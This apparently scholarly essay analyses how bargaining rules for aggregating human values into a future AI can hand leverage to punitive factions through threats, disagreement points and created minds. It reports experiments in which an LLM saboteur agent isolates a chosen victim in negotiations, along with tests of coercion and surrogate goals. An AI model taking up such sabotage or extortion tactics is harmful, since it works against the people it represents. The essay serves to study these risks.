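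Cederborg found a worse case, which also affects two similar methods. He imagines a man who wants one exact design for the successor AI and considers every other design equally worthless. If there are 10²⁴ equally weighted designs, his favourite is a trillion standard deviations above the rest. An ordinary person considers many designs nearly as good as her best and many nearly as bad as her worst, so her best and worst might be ten standard deviations apart. For eight billion such people, these differences add up to 80 billion standard deviations. The man therefore wins by a wide margin, even if they all think his design is the worst possible. Unequal weights could limit the influence of some people like him but not all of them, because the weights must add up to 1 and most of the 10²⁴ designs will have a tiny share.

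MacAskill and colleagues designed their method for moral theories that a person can't otherwise compare, and they tentatively apply it only to the options the person has in a given decision. Those options are few, and moral theories seldom assign value to only one of them. But an AI choosing its own successor has astronomically many options, and a population of billions may include someone with an extremely narrow wish.

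Baker objects more broadly that rescaling prevents fanaticism by ignoring how much is at stake. Baker imagines a person torn between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a joke religion that recommends taking it easy. Rescaling gives taking it easy as much weight as saving lives. Similarly, it gives someone facing torture no more influence than someone facing a mild disappointment. A designer who keeps the raw units has to trust somebody's judgement of how strongly each person feels, but rescaling them discards the information that most clearly favours the victims.

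### A territory for everyone

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* would avoid most joint decisions by giving each person a private utopia. If everyone got an equal share of resources, the punishers in the 1 percent example would get 1 percent and the others would keep the rest. Roko, who made the proposal, argues that distance can replace much policing, because most human conflicts are between people who live close together and hardly anyone pursues a vendetta across an ocean.

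Distance doesn't protect anyone who lives inside the punisher's territory. If he can create minds there, he can create heretics and torment them. Some punishers would find this a poor substitute for tormenting the real heretics, who would still live in peace elsewhere, but others might be content with it.

The others could offer the punishers tribute not to do it, which would bring back bargaining. Suppose that the punishers enjoy tormenting created victims as much as real ones, and that the others would rate a universe full of such torment at −100, as they rate hell. The punishers' 1 percent of the resources would then give them the same leverage as in the earlier case, where equal resources could be used for harm, and the weighted Nash solution would give them a 3 percent chance of tribute. If the others minded the torment only a tenth as much, the chance would be 2 percent. If they rated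 that universe less than 1 unit worse than nothing, no deal would benefit both sides and the torment would go ahead. Protecting the created victims would therefore depend on the others caring enough about them to offer tribute.

A strong enough rule against cruelty to created minds would prevent this, but a consent requirement and a ban on torture wouldn't be enough, because Cederborg's OldSteve would satisfy both. Roko suggests adding a test of how much of a created being's existence is miserable. A stricter approach appears in the discussion of *everything is okay*, a short story about life in a utopia. When a reader asked what rules would govern creating descendants, the story's author replied that children were too hard to figure out and that only copies of people would be allowed. If people could copy only themselves, a punisher couldn't create anyone else to torment, but nobody could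 have children.

Any such limit needs an authority that has access to every territory and can recognise a mind, tell whether it is suffering, and overrule the owner. People must also agree together on what the authority should enforce, because the same rule has to apply everywhere. Roko suggests that an AI-assisted negotiation could produce the basic rules, and expects people to haggle over what rights they have in one another's utopias. Cederborg points out that this negotiation would need a disagreement point too. Territories may still make the problem smaller, since agreeing on a ban on cruelty is easier than agreeing on the whole future.

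Roko's mechanism for settling disputes would add a danger. Anyone could stop a computation in another person's utopia by giving up as many resources as it used, and both sets of resources would be destroyed. Roko hoped this loss would encourage people to compromise. Cederborg replied that ten people with modest needs could pool their resources, wipe out nine people they disliked, and live on what was left. Under the same rule, a 55 percent majority could give up most of its share to leave the other 45 percent with nothing. The punishers in the 1 percent example could ruin nearly as many people as there were punishers.

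Roko answered that the system should forbid threats, and that such a hostile majority would have prevented anyone from building it. But Cederborg's groups destroy other people's resources because they want to, not to carry out a threat, so a ban on threats wouldn't stop them. Cederborg also doubts that people today would block the plan merely because their extrapolated selves would dislike a clause in it.

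Roko suggested keeping each personal AI ignorant of particular outsiders. Cederborg objected that this would mean erasing every memory of those people, including memories of conversations about them, and that a clever AI could still find traces of them in their friends and families. Roko acknowledged that an AI that had never heard of Steve could also create and mistreat somebody very like him, because a wish to hurt one person is often a wish to hurt anyone of that kind.

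### Boundaries around persons

A territory can be as small as one person. Critch's boundaries, described earlier as a starting point for bargaining, could also be a fixed limit on what an AI may do. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* includes the idea of AI systems that verifiably respect people's natural boundaries without needing to care about people for their own sake.

*Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* proposes a mathematical definition of boundaries using Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that once you know the state of the blanket, looking at the outside tells you nothing more about the inside. A person's blanket might consist of her sensory inputs and her actions. If information from outside gets past the blanket, something has pierced her boundary.

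A flawless boundary of this kind would stop an AI from tampering with Steve's brain, but not from tormenting minds elsewhere that he would care about. This was Cederborg's objection to Critch. In *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* (2024), Cederborg adds that if the AI never told Steve, nothing inside his boundary would change. The AI also wouldn't need to look inside the boundary if someone who already knew Steve could tell it which minds to create. The created minds would suffer whether or not Steve can be harmed by something he never learns about, which some readers will doubt.

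The boundary can't expand to cover everything Steve cares about, because other people care about some of the same things. Intef and Ahmose, for example, both cared about the same temple stones. Cederborg would instead extend it to cover which preferences about Steve the AI adopts, which is the idea behind his filter. These extensions don't overlap, because each covers only preferences about one person.

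A commenter on that post preferred to use nation-states as the territories, with each making its own laws as it does now and a minimal world government preventing catastrophes. This plan avoids handing the future to a single AI, but a minority in a hostile state would be no safer than it is now.

### The rules compared

The table gives the punishers' chance of tribute in the 1 percent example, or their share of the resources with separate territories. Hell is 100 times as bad as the good future is good.

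| Rule or fix | What the punishers get | Who remains at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Nash, from the imagined lottery | 3% | Anyone whom a small group wants to hurt very badly |
| The same, from each party's worst outcome | 100% | Nearly everyone, even if the faction is tiny |
| The same, from doing nothing | 1% | Everyone, if some people would rather have no AI than a merciful one |
| The same, from a present in which the punishers persecute people | 21% | People already living under persecution |
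| The same, from equal resources usable for harm | 3% | Anyone who can be badly hurt at little cost |
| The same, from a lottery whose winner may not harm anyone | 1% | People hurt in ways that the definition of harm misses |
| Only Pareto improvements on having no AI | 1% | Everyone, if one person vetoes every proposal |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, from the lottery | 51% | Large groups, because numbers don't count |
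| Weighted Nash from doing nothing, with the lottery as a minimum | 2% | Targets of punishers who care little for resources |
| Weighted ROSE, from the lottery | 3% | Targets of punishers who care little for resources |
| Cederborg's filter | 1% | Created minds, and people hurt as a side effect |
| Yudkowsky's check on the lottery bargain | 3%, or possibly 0% under the fallback | People whom the fallback leaves out |
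| Majority or Condorcet rule | 0% | Any minority facing a united majority |
| Sum in raw units | 0% | A few people whom a great many mildly dislike |
| Sum on a 0-to-1 scale | 0%, but 100% once *K* passes 197 | Everyone, if a few people care about only one thing |
| Sum with equal variance and equally weighted outcomes | 0%, but 100% once *K* passes about 171 | Everyone, if one person has an extremely narrow wish |
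| Territories with no limit on creating minds | 1%, or about 3% if the others pay to spare created victims | Minds created to suffer |
| Territories with a limit on creating minds | 1% | Minds whose suffering the inspectors fail to recognise |

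## Whether these conditions would hold in practice

Punishers get more than their share in the 1 percent example only if four conditions hold. First, some people must want others to suffer. Second, that wish must survive whatever reflection the procedure puts them through. Third, extreme harm must be possible and must count in the bargain. Fourth, no rule may exclude the wish or forbid the harm. The designer decides whether to include such a rule.

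Some people probably do want others to suffer. A commenter debating Cederborg cited a survey in which more than 16 percent of respondents agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Some respondents were surely posturing, but one sincere punisher in a hundred is enough to distort a bargain. There is much more disagreement about whether such people would still want this after reflection.

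### Whether the wish to punish survives reflection

Arbital gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulets, the enemies of Romeo's family in Shakespeare's play. A long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time might change his mind. In another example, a man campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he is acting out of kindness. If he could see a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and might drop the campaign.

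Both men change their minds because their wish conflicts with something they care about more. The avenger cares what happens to civilisation, and the campaigner wants to be acting out of kindness. But suppose a man thinks the Capulets deserve to suffer because they killed his brother. He can accept everything he hears about the long-run effects of feuds and reply that he never wanted revenge for its effects.

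Cederborg replies that a duty to punish need not rest on any factual error. Bob, who thinks an AI that spares heretics is unethical, doesn't reach that view through a chain of reasoning. For him, one particular outrage makes whoever commits it unethical, whatever else they do, just as a man who has committed murder remains a murderer however he behaves afterwards. Cederborg thinks this simplicity makes the attitude stable, because there are no premises for new information to overturn. He doesn't think an objective moral truth would help either. If Bob learned that such a truth condemned punishing heretics, he could still object to an AI whose values clashed so badly with his own.

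The commenter's best argument against this was that heresy may mean nothing once everyone knows what the universe is like. If Bob wants to punish heretics because they defied a god, and there is no such god, he has made a factual mistake that extrapolation would correct. This could remove many religious punishers, but it would have much less effect on the woman who wants her brother's murderer to suffer, since she may have all her facts right. Even the commenter, who was arguing for the optimistic side, gave only roughly a 20 percent chance that views like Bob's would not survive extrapolation.

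There are also general reasons to doubt that reflection brings people's moral views closer together. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, compares moral reflection to walking. People who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in different directions are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. On this view, people agree now partly because they have reflected so little.

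Moorhouse and MacAskill then consider whether there is a moral truth to find. If there isn't, people have to choose how to reflect as well as what to conclude. One person may trust his first intuitions and another may prefer a simple theory, and they can end up disagreeing without either making a mistake. If there is a moral truth, people might learn it and still not be motivated to act on it. The philosopher Tyler John (tylermjohn on the Effective Altruism Forum) is similarly pessimistic after a decade in philosophy, and expects further deliberation to reveal more points on which people can disagree.

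These arguments are general, and they don't show that punitive wishes would survive more often than others. If reflection leads people to different views, some will lose the wish to punish and others will acquire it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that people moderate their views because they suffer for holding unusual ones. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A procedure that frees people from such pressure could bring out harsher views as well as kinder ones.

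How much reflection has to achieve depends on the bargaining rule. Under the weighted Nash solution with the imagined lottery, a 1 percent faction of punishers gets a 12 percent chance of tribute when hell is 1,000 times as bad as the good future is good. If reflection led nine in ten of them to stop wanting punishment, the chance would fall to 0.3 percent, so reflection could help a great deal without changing every punisher's mind. But the remaining punishers may be the hardest to satisfy with tribute. If they valued tribute at only a hundredth of what hell is worth to them, instead of half, the chance of tribute would be 10 percent. And if the AI may make only Pareto improvements on a world without it, a single person like Bob could block everything.

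Cederborg advises designers against picking whichever extrapolation method most reliably makes Bob harmless, because the same method would be applied to everyone and nobody knows what else it would change. He would rather extrapolate Bob honestly and rely on a filter to protect Bob's targets.

### Bargaining between real groups

In parliamentary CEV, the AI extrapolates everyone's values, with or without their consent. If groups with advanced AI bargain with each other directly, each can decide how much to reflect. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would see little point in open-ended moral reflection, or would regard their idealised selves as alien. They expect many people to use AI advisers as politicians use human ones, choosing those who share their outlook and asking how to get what they already want. A punisher who did that would still want to punish when he began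 to negotiate.

Moorhouse and MacAskill still think that trade between groups with different values is the most likely way to reach a future that achieves most of what it could. For example, if most people want a pleasant, recognisable human society and a small group wants as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe, the majority could take the Milky Way and the small group all the other reachable galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they want.

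Threats could spoil this. In their example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't care about them at all. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for purposes he considers worthless. In a trade, both sides can agree that the deal and the means of enforcing it have made the world no worse. Under the threat, Bob loses whether he pays or refuses, and in either case he would probably think the world better off if Alice had never existed. Gauthier used the same comparison, with a world in which the other person is absent, to decide which advantages a bargainer may bring into a negotiation.

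Even if groups carry out few threats, the losses could be enormous. Suppose 1 percent of all resources go into carrying out threats, and each unit spent this way does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. The good comes to 0.99 and the harm to 1, so the whole future is worth slightly less than nothing. The same numbers made the imagined lottery in the 1 percent example worth −0.01 to the others, but here they describe how resources are actually spent.

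Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons why harm might weigh so much. On some moral views, suffering may matter more than happiness, or there may be a limit to how good the world can be but not to how bad. It may also take fewer resources to make something terrible than to make anything good enough to compensate for it. Threats could do great harm even if nobody carried them out, because people with the best values may be the least willing to make threats and could lose most of their resources to extortion.

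The damage also depends on how a moral view adds things up. Some views put a ceiling on value, so that beyond a certain point more good things make the world no better. For example, suppose the ceiling is 10, and a future contains 1,000 units of good and 20 units of bad from executed threats. If a view subtracts the bad before applying the ceiling, the total is 980, so the future still scores 10 and the threats make no difference. If it applies the ceiling to the good alone, the future scores 10 minus 20, or −10, so a few executed threats outweigh all the good.

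| How the moral view counts value | Prospects if threats use up a small but meaningful share of resources |
|---|---|
| Ceiling on value, bad subtracted first, bad not much weightier than good | A mostly great future is likely |
| The same, but bad is much weightier | A mostly great future is unlikely |
| Ceiling on good alone, and a floor on bad that is at least as deep | Good and bad cancel out at best |
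| Ceiling on good alone, and no floor on bad or a far deeper one | The future is probably worse than nothing |
| No ceiling, bad not much weightier than good | Uncertain, and poor unless other groups' projects also serve this view |
| No ceiling, and bad is much weightier | A mostly great future is unlikely |

Without such threats, trade would still go badly only for views on which value keeps rising in proportion to resources, because people who hold them can't be satisfied with a small share. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think it worth trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices.

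Threats could be outlawed, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that all the groups would agree to a law that reliably prevented them, or that such a law would last. They don't develop the point, but one problem is that a group that expects to gain from threats has no reason to accept a ban without compensation, and compensating it would reward it for being dangerous. A ban also wouldn't stop sincere punishers, who can be cruel without threatening anyone.

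Advanced AI could make both trade and extortion easier. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect it to provide iron-clad contracts, which would let groups trade without trusting each other. But a group could bind itself to carry out threats in the same way. In his summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill also mentions groups that change their own values to make their threats believable, as Tom did when he acquired a taste for hurting Vera.

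Wealth may also make punishers harder to buy off. As people get richer, they satisfy their ordinary wants, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect most resources to go to whichever wishes keep growing with the means to satisfy them. They note that such wishes need not be kind. A punisher who is short of money may drop his demand in return for a comfortable life. Once he owns more than he could ever use, another galaxy may mean little to him, while his wish to see heretics suffer may be as strong as ever. In the 1 percent example, if the value of tribute to the punishers fell from 0.5 to 0.02, their chance of receiving tribute would rise from 3 to 51 percent. This suggests bargaining early, though people would then be bargaining before they had reflected much.

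One reader of the summary asked why blackmail should remain a problem if there is a moral truth. More intelligent people would presumably better understand how uncertain their moral views are, and so might hesitate to do things that others consider terrible. That could restrain a fanatic, but not a racketeer who already knows that arson is wrong and only wants the money.

Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked deeply into threats, and that there is little public writing about them, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. MacAskill's best guess is that, if humanity survives, the future will achieve 5 to 10 percent of its potential value. His optimism about trade sets aside the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, which he calls "a big caveat". That risk is the most important part of the question for anyone worried about punitive factions,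 so his estimate gives little reassurance about them.

### Systems that already combine people's values

Some current systems already send AI delegates to deliberate for people who are absent, though they are a long way from dividing up galaxies. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that works this way. An AI agent interviews each user, writes down what it learns and joins debates on the user's behalf, often without the user's knowledge at the time. The agents write statements that they think the group could accept, and each agent ranks all the statements. A voting rule called the Schulze method then picks the winner. When the paper was written, the site had 159 agents and had held 140 deliberations.

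Habermolt has no disagreement point because some statement always wins, so an agent can't get a better deal by threatening to let the talks fail. It uses the Schulze method, a Condorcet rule, so a punitive 1 percent would gain nothing, but a united majority could get its way at a minority's expense. Users may hold any opinion about other people, and the design that Low and colleagues describe doesn't filter out hostile ones. The output is only a statement, so at present Habermolt can recommend something unpleasant but can't carry it out.

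The agents are also far from the perfect delegates in Cederborg's thought experiment. Those that joined debates on their own wrote opinions that were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 such opinions began with the same four words. Users are supposed to correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents had ever revised one. A fanatic's agent might therefore make his views bland. This would accidentally protect his victims, but the same effect would also weaken their objections.

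Low and Duys warn in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that people could manipulate the outcome by sending several agents or by making their agent more extreme than they are. Extra agents would be even more dangerous in a bargain than in a vote, so a bargaining rule that weights groups by size needs a reliable way to count people. If each punisher in the 1 percent example sent ten delegates and everyone else sent one, the punishers would have about 9 percent of the delegates. The weighted Nash solution with the imagined lottery would then give them tribute for certain, instead of a 3 percent chance of it.

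Other tools apply the moral parliament to the doubts of a single person or organisation. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* explains the options in the organisation's Moral Parliament Tool, which helps people divide charitable spending between projects when they are unsure which worldview is right. Users can combine worldviews by several kinds of voting or by Nash bargaining. If the worldviews reach no bargain, each spends its share of the budget as it likes. In the 1 percent example, this same starting point gave punishers a 3 percent chance of tribute when they could spend their share on harm.

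Punitive factions would have little use for their influence in the tool, because the choices are charitable projects. Rethink Priorities asks whether a worldview should be allowed to extort concessions from others and how a designer could formally prohibit it, but doesn't answer either question. That may do no harm in charitable giving, but a designer who used the same method to decide what a powerful AI should do would need an answer.

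An early design by Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler uses language models as delegates, one each for utilitarianism, virtue ethics and deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties. Each delegate drafts an answer to a moral question, the others revise it, and each then scores every answer between 0 and 1. The answer with the highest weighted total wins. The design has no disagreement point because adding up scores doesn't require one. One weakness, shared by any sum of scores on a 0-to-1 scale, is that a delegate that cares about only one thing can use the whole scale for it. Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring. Models that saw 40 examples came much closer to human scores on 20 new ones than models that saw none.

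Engineers also use the Nash solution to train AI models, but the bargainers are parts of the training process. When a model learns several tasks at once, a change that improves its performance on one often worsens its performance on another. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes earlier work that treats the tasks as bargainers and uses the unchanged model as the disagreement point. The paper itself combines a model's specialised components in a similar way. In *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026), the training goals first compete until they reach an equilibrium. That equilibrium becomes the disagreement point, and a second phase looks for a model that does better on every goal.

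Training tasks don't have preferences about each other, so neither method needs a rule for whether to count such preferences. A developer who replaced the tasks with groups of people would need one, and might keep the method's disagreement point without considering whether it still suited the problem. A disagreement point of no change resembles the fallback of doing nothing, which gave the punishers 1 percent. A competitive equilibrium resembles the fallback in which each side does whatever is best for itself given what the others do. Under that fallback, a group that enjoyed hurting people would keep hurting them and could demand concessions in return for stopping.

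Tyler John wants someone to build a "bargain solver" that would work out the best deal for a group of people and align an AI with it, and he has offered to help find funding. He objects that existing democratic methods align AI with documents written by citizens' assemblies, which lose information about how much people care. A bargain solver would keep that information, including how badly some people want to hurt others and how much their victims dread it, so it would need a safe disagreement point or a filter from the start.

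### Experiments with hostile negotiators

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave when another party negotiates in bad faith. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) had six agents negotiate over a project such as an airport. Each agent had secret scores for the options and a minimum it would accept. The agents had five issues to settle and 720 possible deals, of which about 55 were acceptable to enough parties. When all six were cooperative, GPT-4 agents with the best prompts reached an acceptable final deal in 81 percent of games.

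In another version, one agent tried to sabotage the talks. It scored more if they failed than it could from any deal. If a deal looked likely anyway, it was told to maximise its own score while lowering a chosen victim's. This comes close to a sincere punisher who would rather have no AI than a merciful one. The saboteur had no veto, since the other five could agree without it. It was told to isolate the victim by backing deals that the victim would oppose but others might support. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that such an agent could build a coalition against its target, much as Cederborg's fanatics recruited the mild heretics against the severe ones. Today's models are far more capable, so the result shows that the tactic is possible but is weak evidence of how often it would work now.

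Open threats may be a less effective tactic. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated a meeting time. An agent that used coercion gained little on average, because more of the talks ended without a deal.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether a model can treat a harmless threat as seriously as a harmful one. A surrogate goal, such as protecting the worthless coin in the example of Vera's agent, requires this. They wrote 101 scenarios with two versions of each threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an advertisement or it will spend money spreading damaging rumours about him. In the other version of the threat, the company says it will burn the same amount of its own money. They put each threat to the models 20 times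 and compared how often the models gave in to each version.

Explaining the idea in a prompt worked badly. Extra training on examples worked best, and a method with three separate prompts came a close second. The first prompt detects the threat to burn money, the second rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and the third asks for a response without revealing the change. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. In other situations where money might burn, it changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the extra training. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and they answered one-off questions instead of bargaining with a live opponent.

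In preliminary tests, some models seemed never to give in to threats, while even strong models often gave in to pointless ones, such as a threat to waste money on something the victim had no reason to mind. The researchers had to adjust their instructions to get more varied and sensible answers. Either habit would be a problem in a delegate, because yielding to pointless threats encourages everyone to make them, and never yielding rules out the small payments that would satisfy some sincere punishers.

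None of these three studies weights delegates by population or has them bargain under an imagined lottery. The evidence that a small punitive faction would have leverage in a moral parliament therefore still comes only from calculation. An experiment would be easy to set up with current models, and could start with the example of the five friends and the cake.

### Whether any real system would be this clean

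One objection is that nobody is going to build parliamentary CEV, so the flaw Cederborg found in it is only theoretical. Arbital describes CEV as far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a machine smarter than humans. Even phrases like "know more" are hard to define and involve value judgements, and an AI with an open-ended mission is harder to make safe than one with a limited task. Yudkowsky would start with a limited task and leave CEV for a later machine, and in a 2023 note he doubts that ordinary humans should attempt it at all. Real systems will also have vague goals, crude models of what people want and delegates who make mistakes.

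The objection is right about the most extreme cases. No foreseeable delegate will weigh 10¹⁵ years of torment against a slightly smaller chance of something worse, and the exact percentages in the 1 percent example would mean little in a system that could only guess at people's utilities. But a punitive group's leverage doesn't depend on precise utilities. The friends lost their cake to the sadist in an example that used only a few rough preferences and a one-in-five chance of a spanking. Rough estimates could worsen the problem as well as ease it. If delegates bargain under the imagined lottery, a group gains by seeming more hateful than it is, and it can more easily fool a system that estimates utilities crudely.

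Flaws in CEV's design also matter because CEV is partly meant as a plan that rival groups can agree on long before anyone can build it. Parts of a design can appear in other proposals too. In 2023, for example, Davidad chose the random-dictator point for his Nash bargain.

Messy systems may also have a disagreement point that nobody chose. A developer might ask a language model to imagine how everyone affected would negotiate, without specifying what happens if they fail to agree. The model would then have to assume an outcome, perhaps a different one each time, and the developer might never find out what it was. In the 1 percent example, that assumption alone can move the punishers' chance of tribute from 1 percent to 100 percent.
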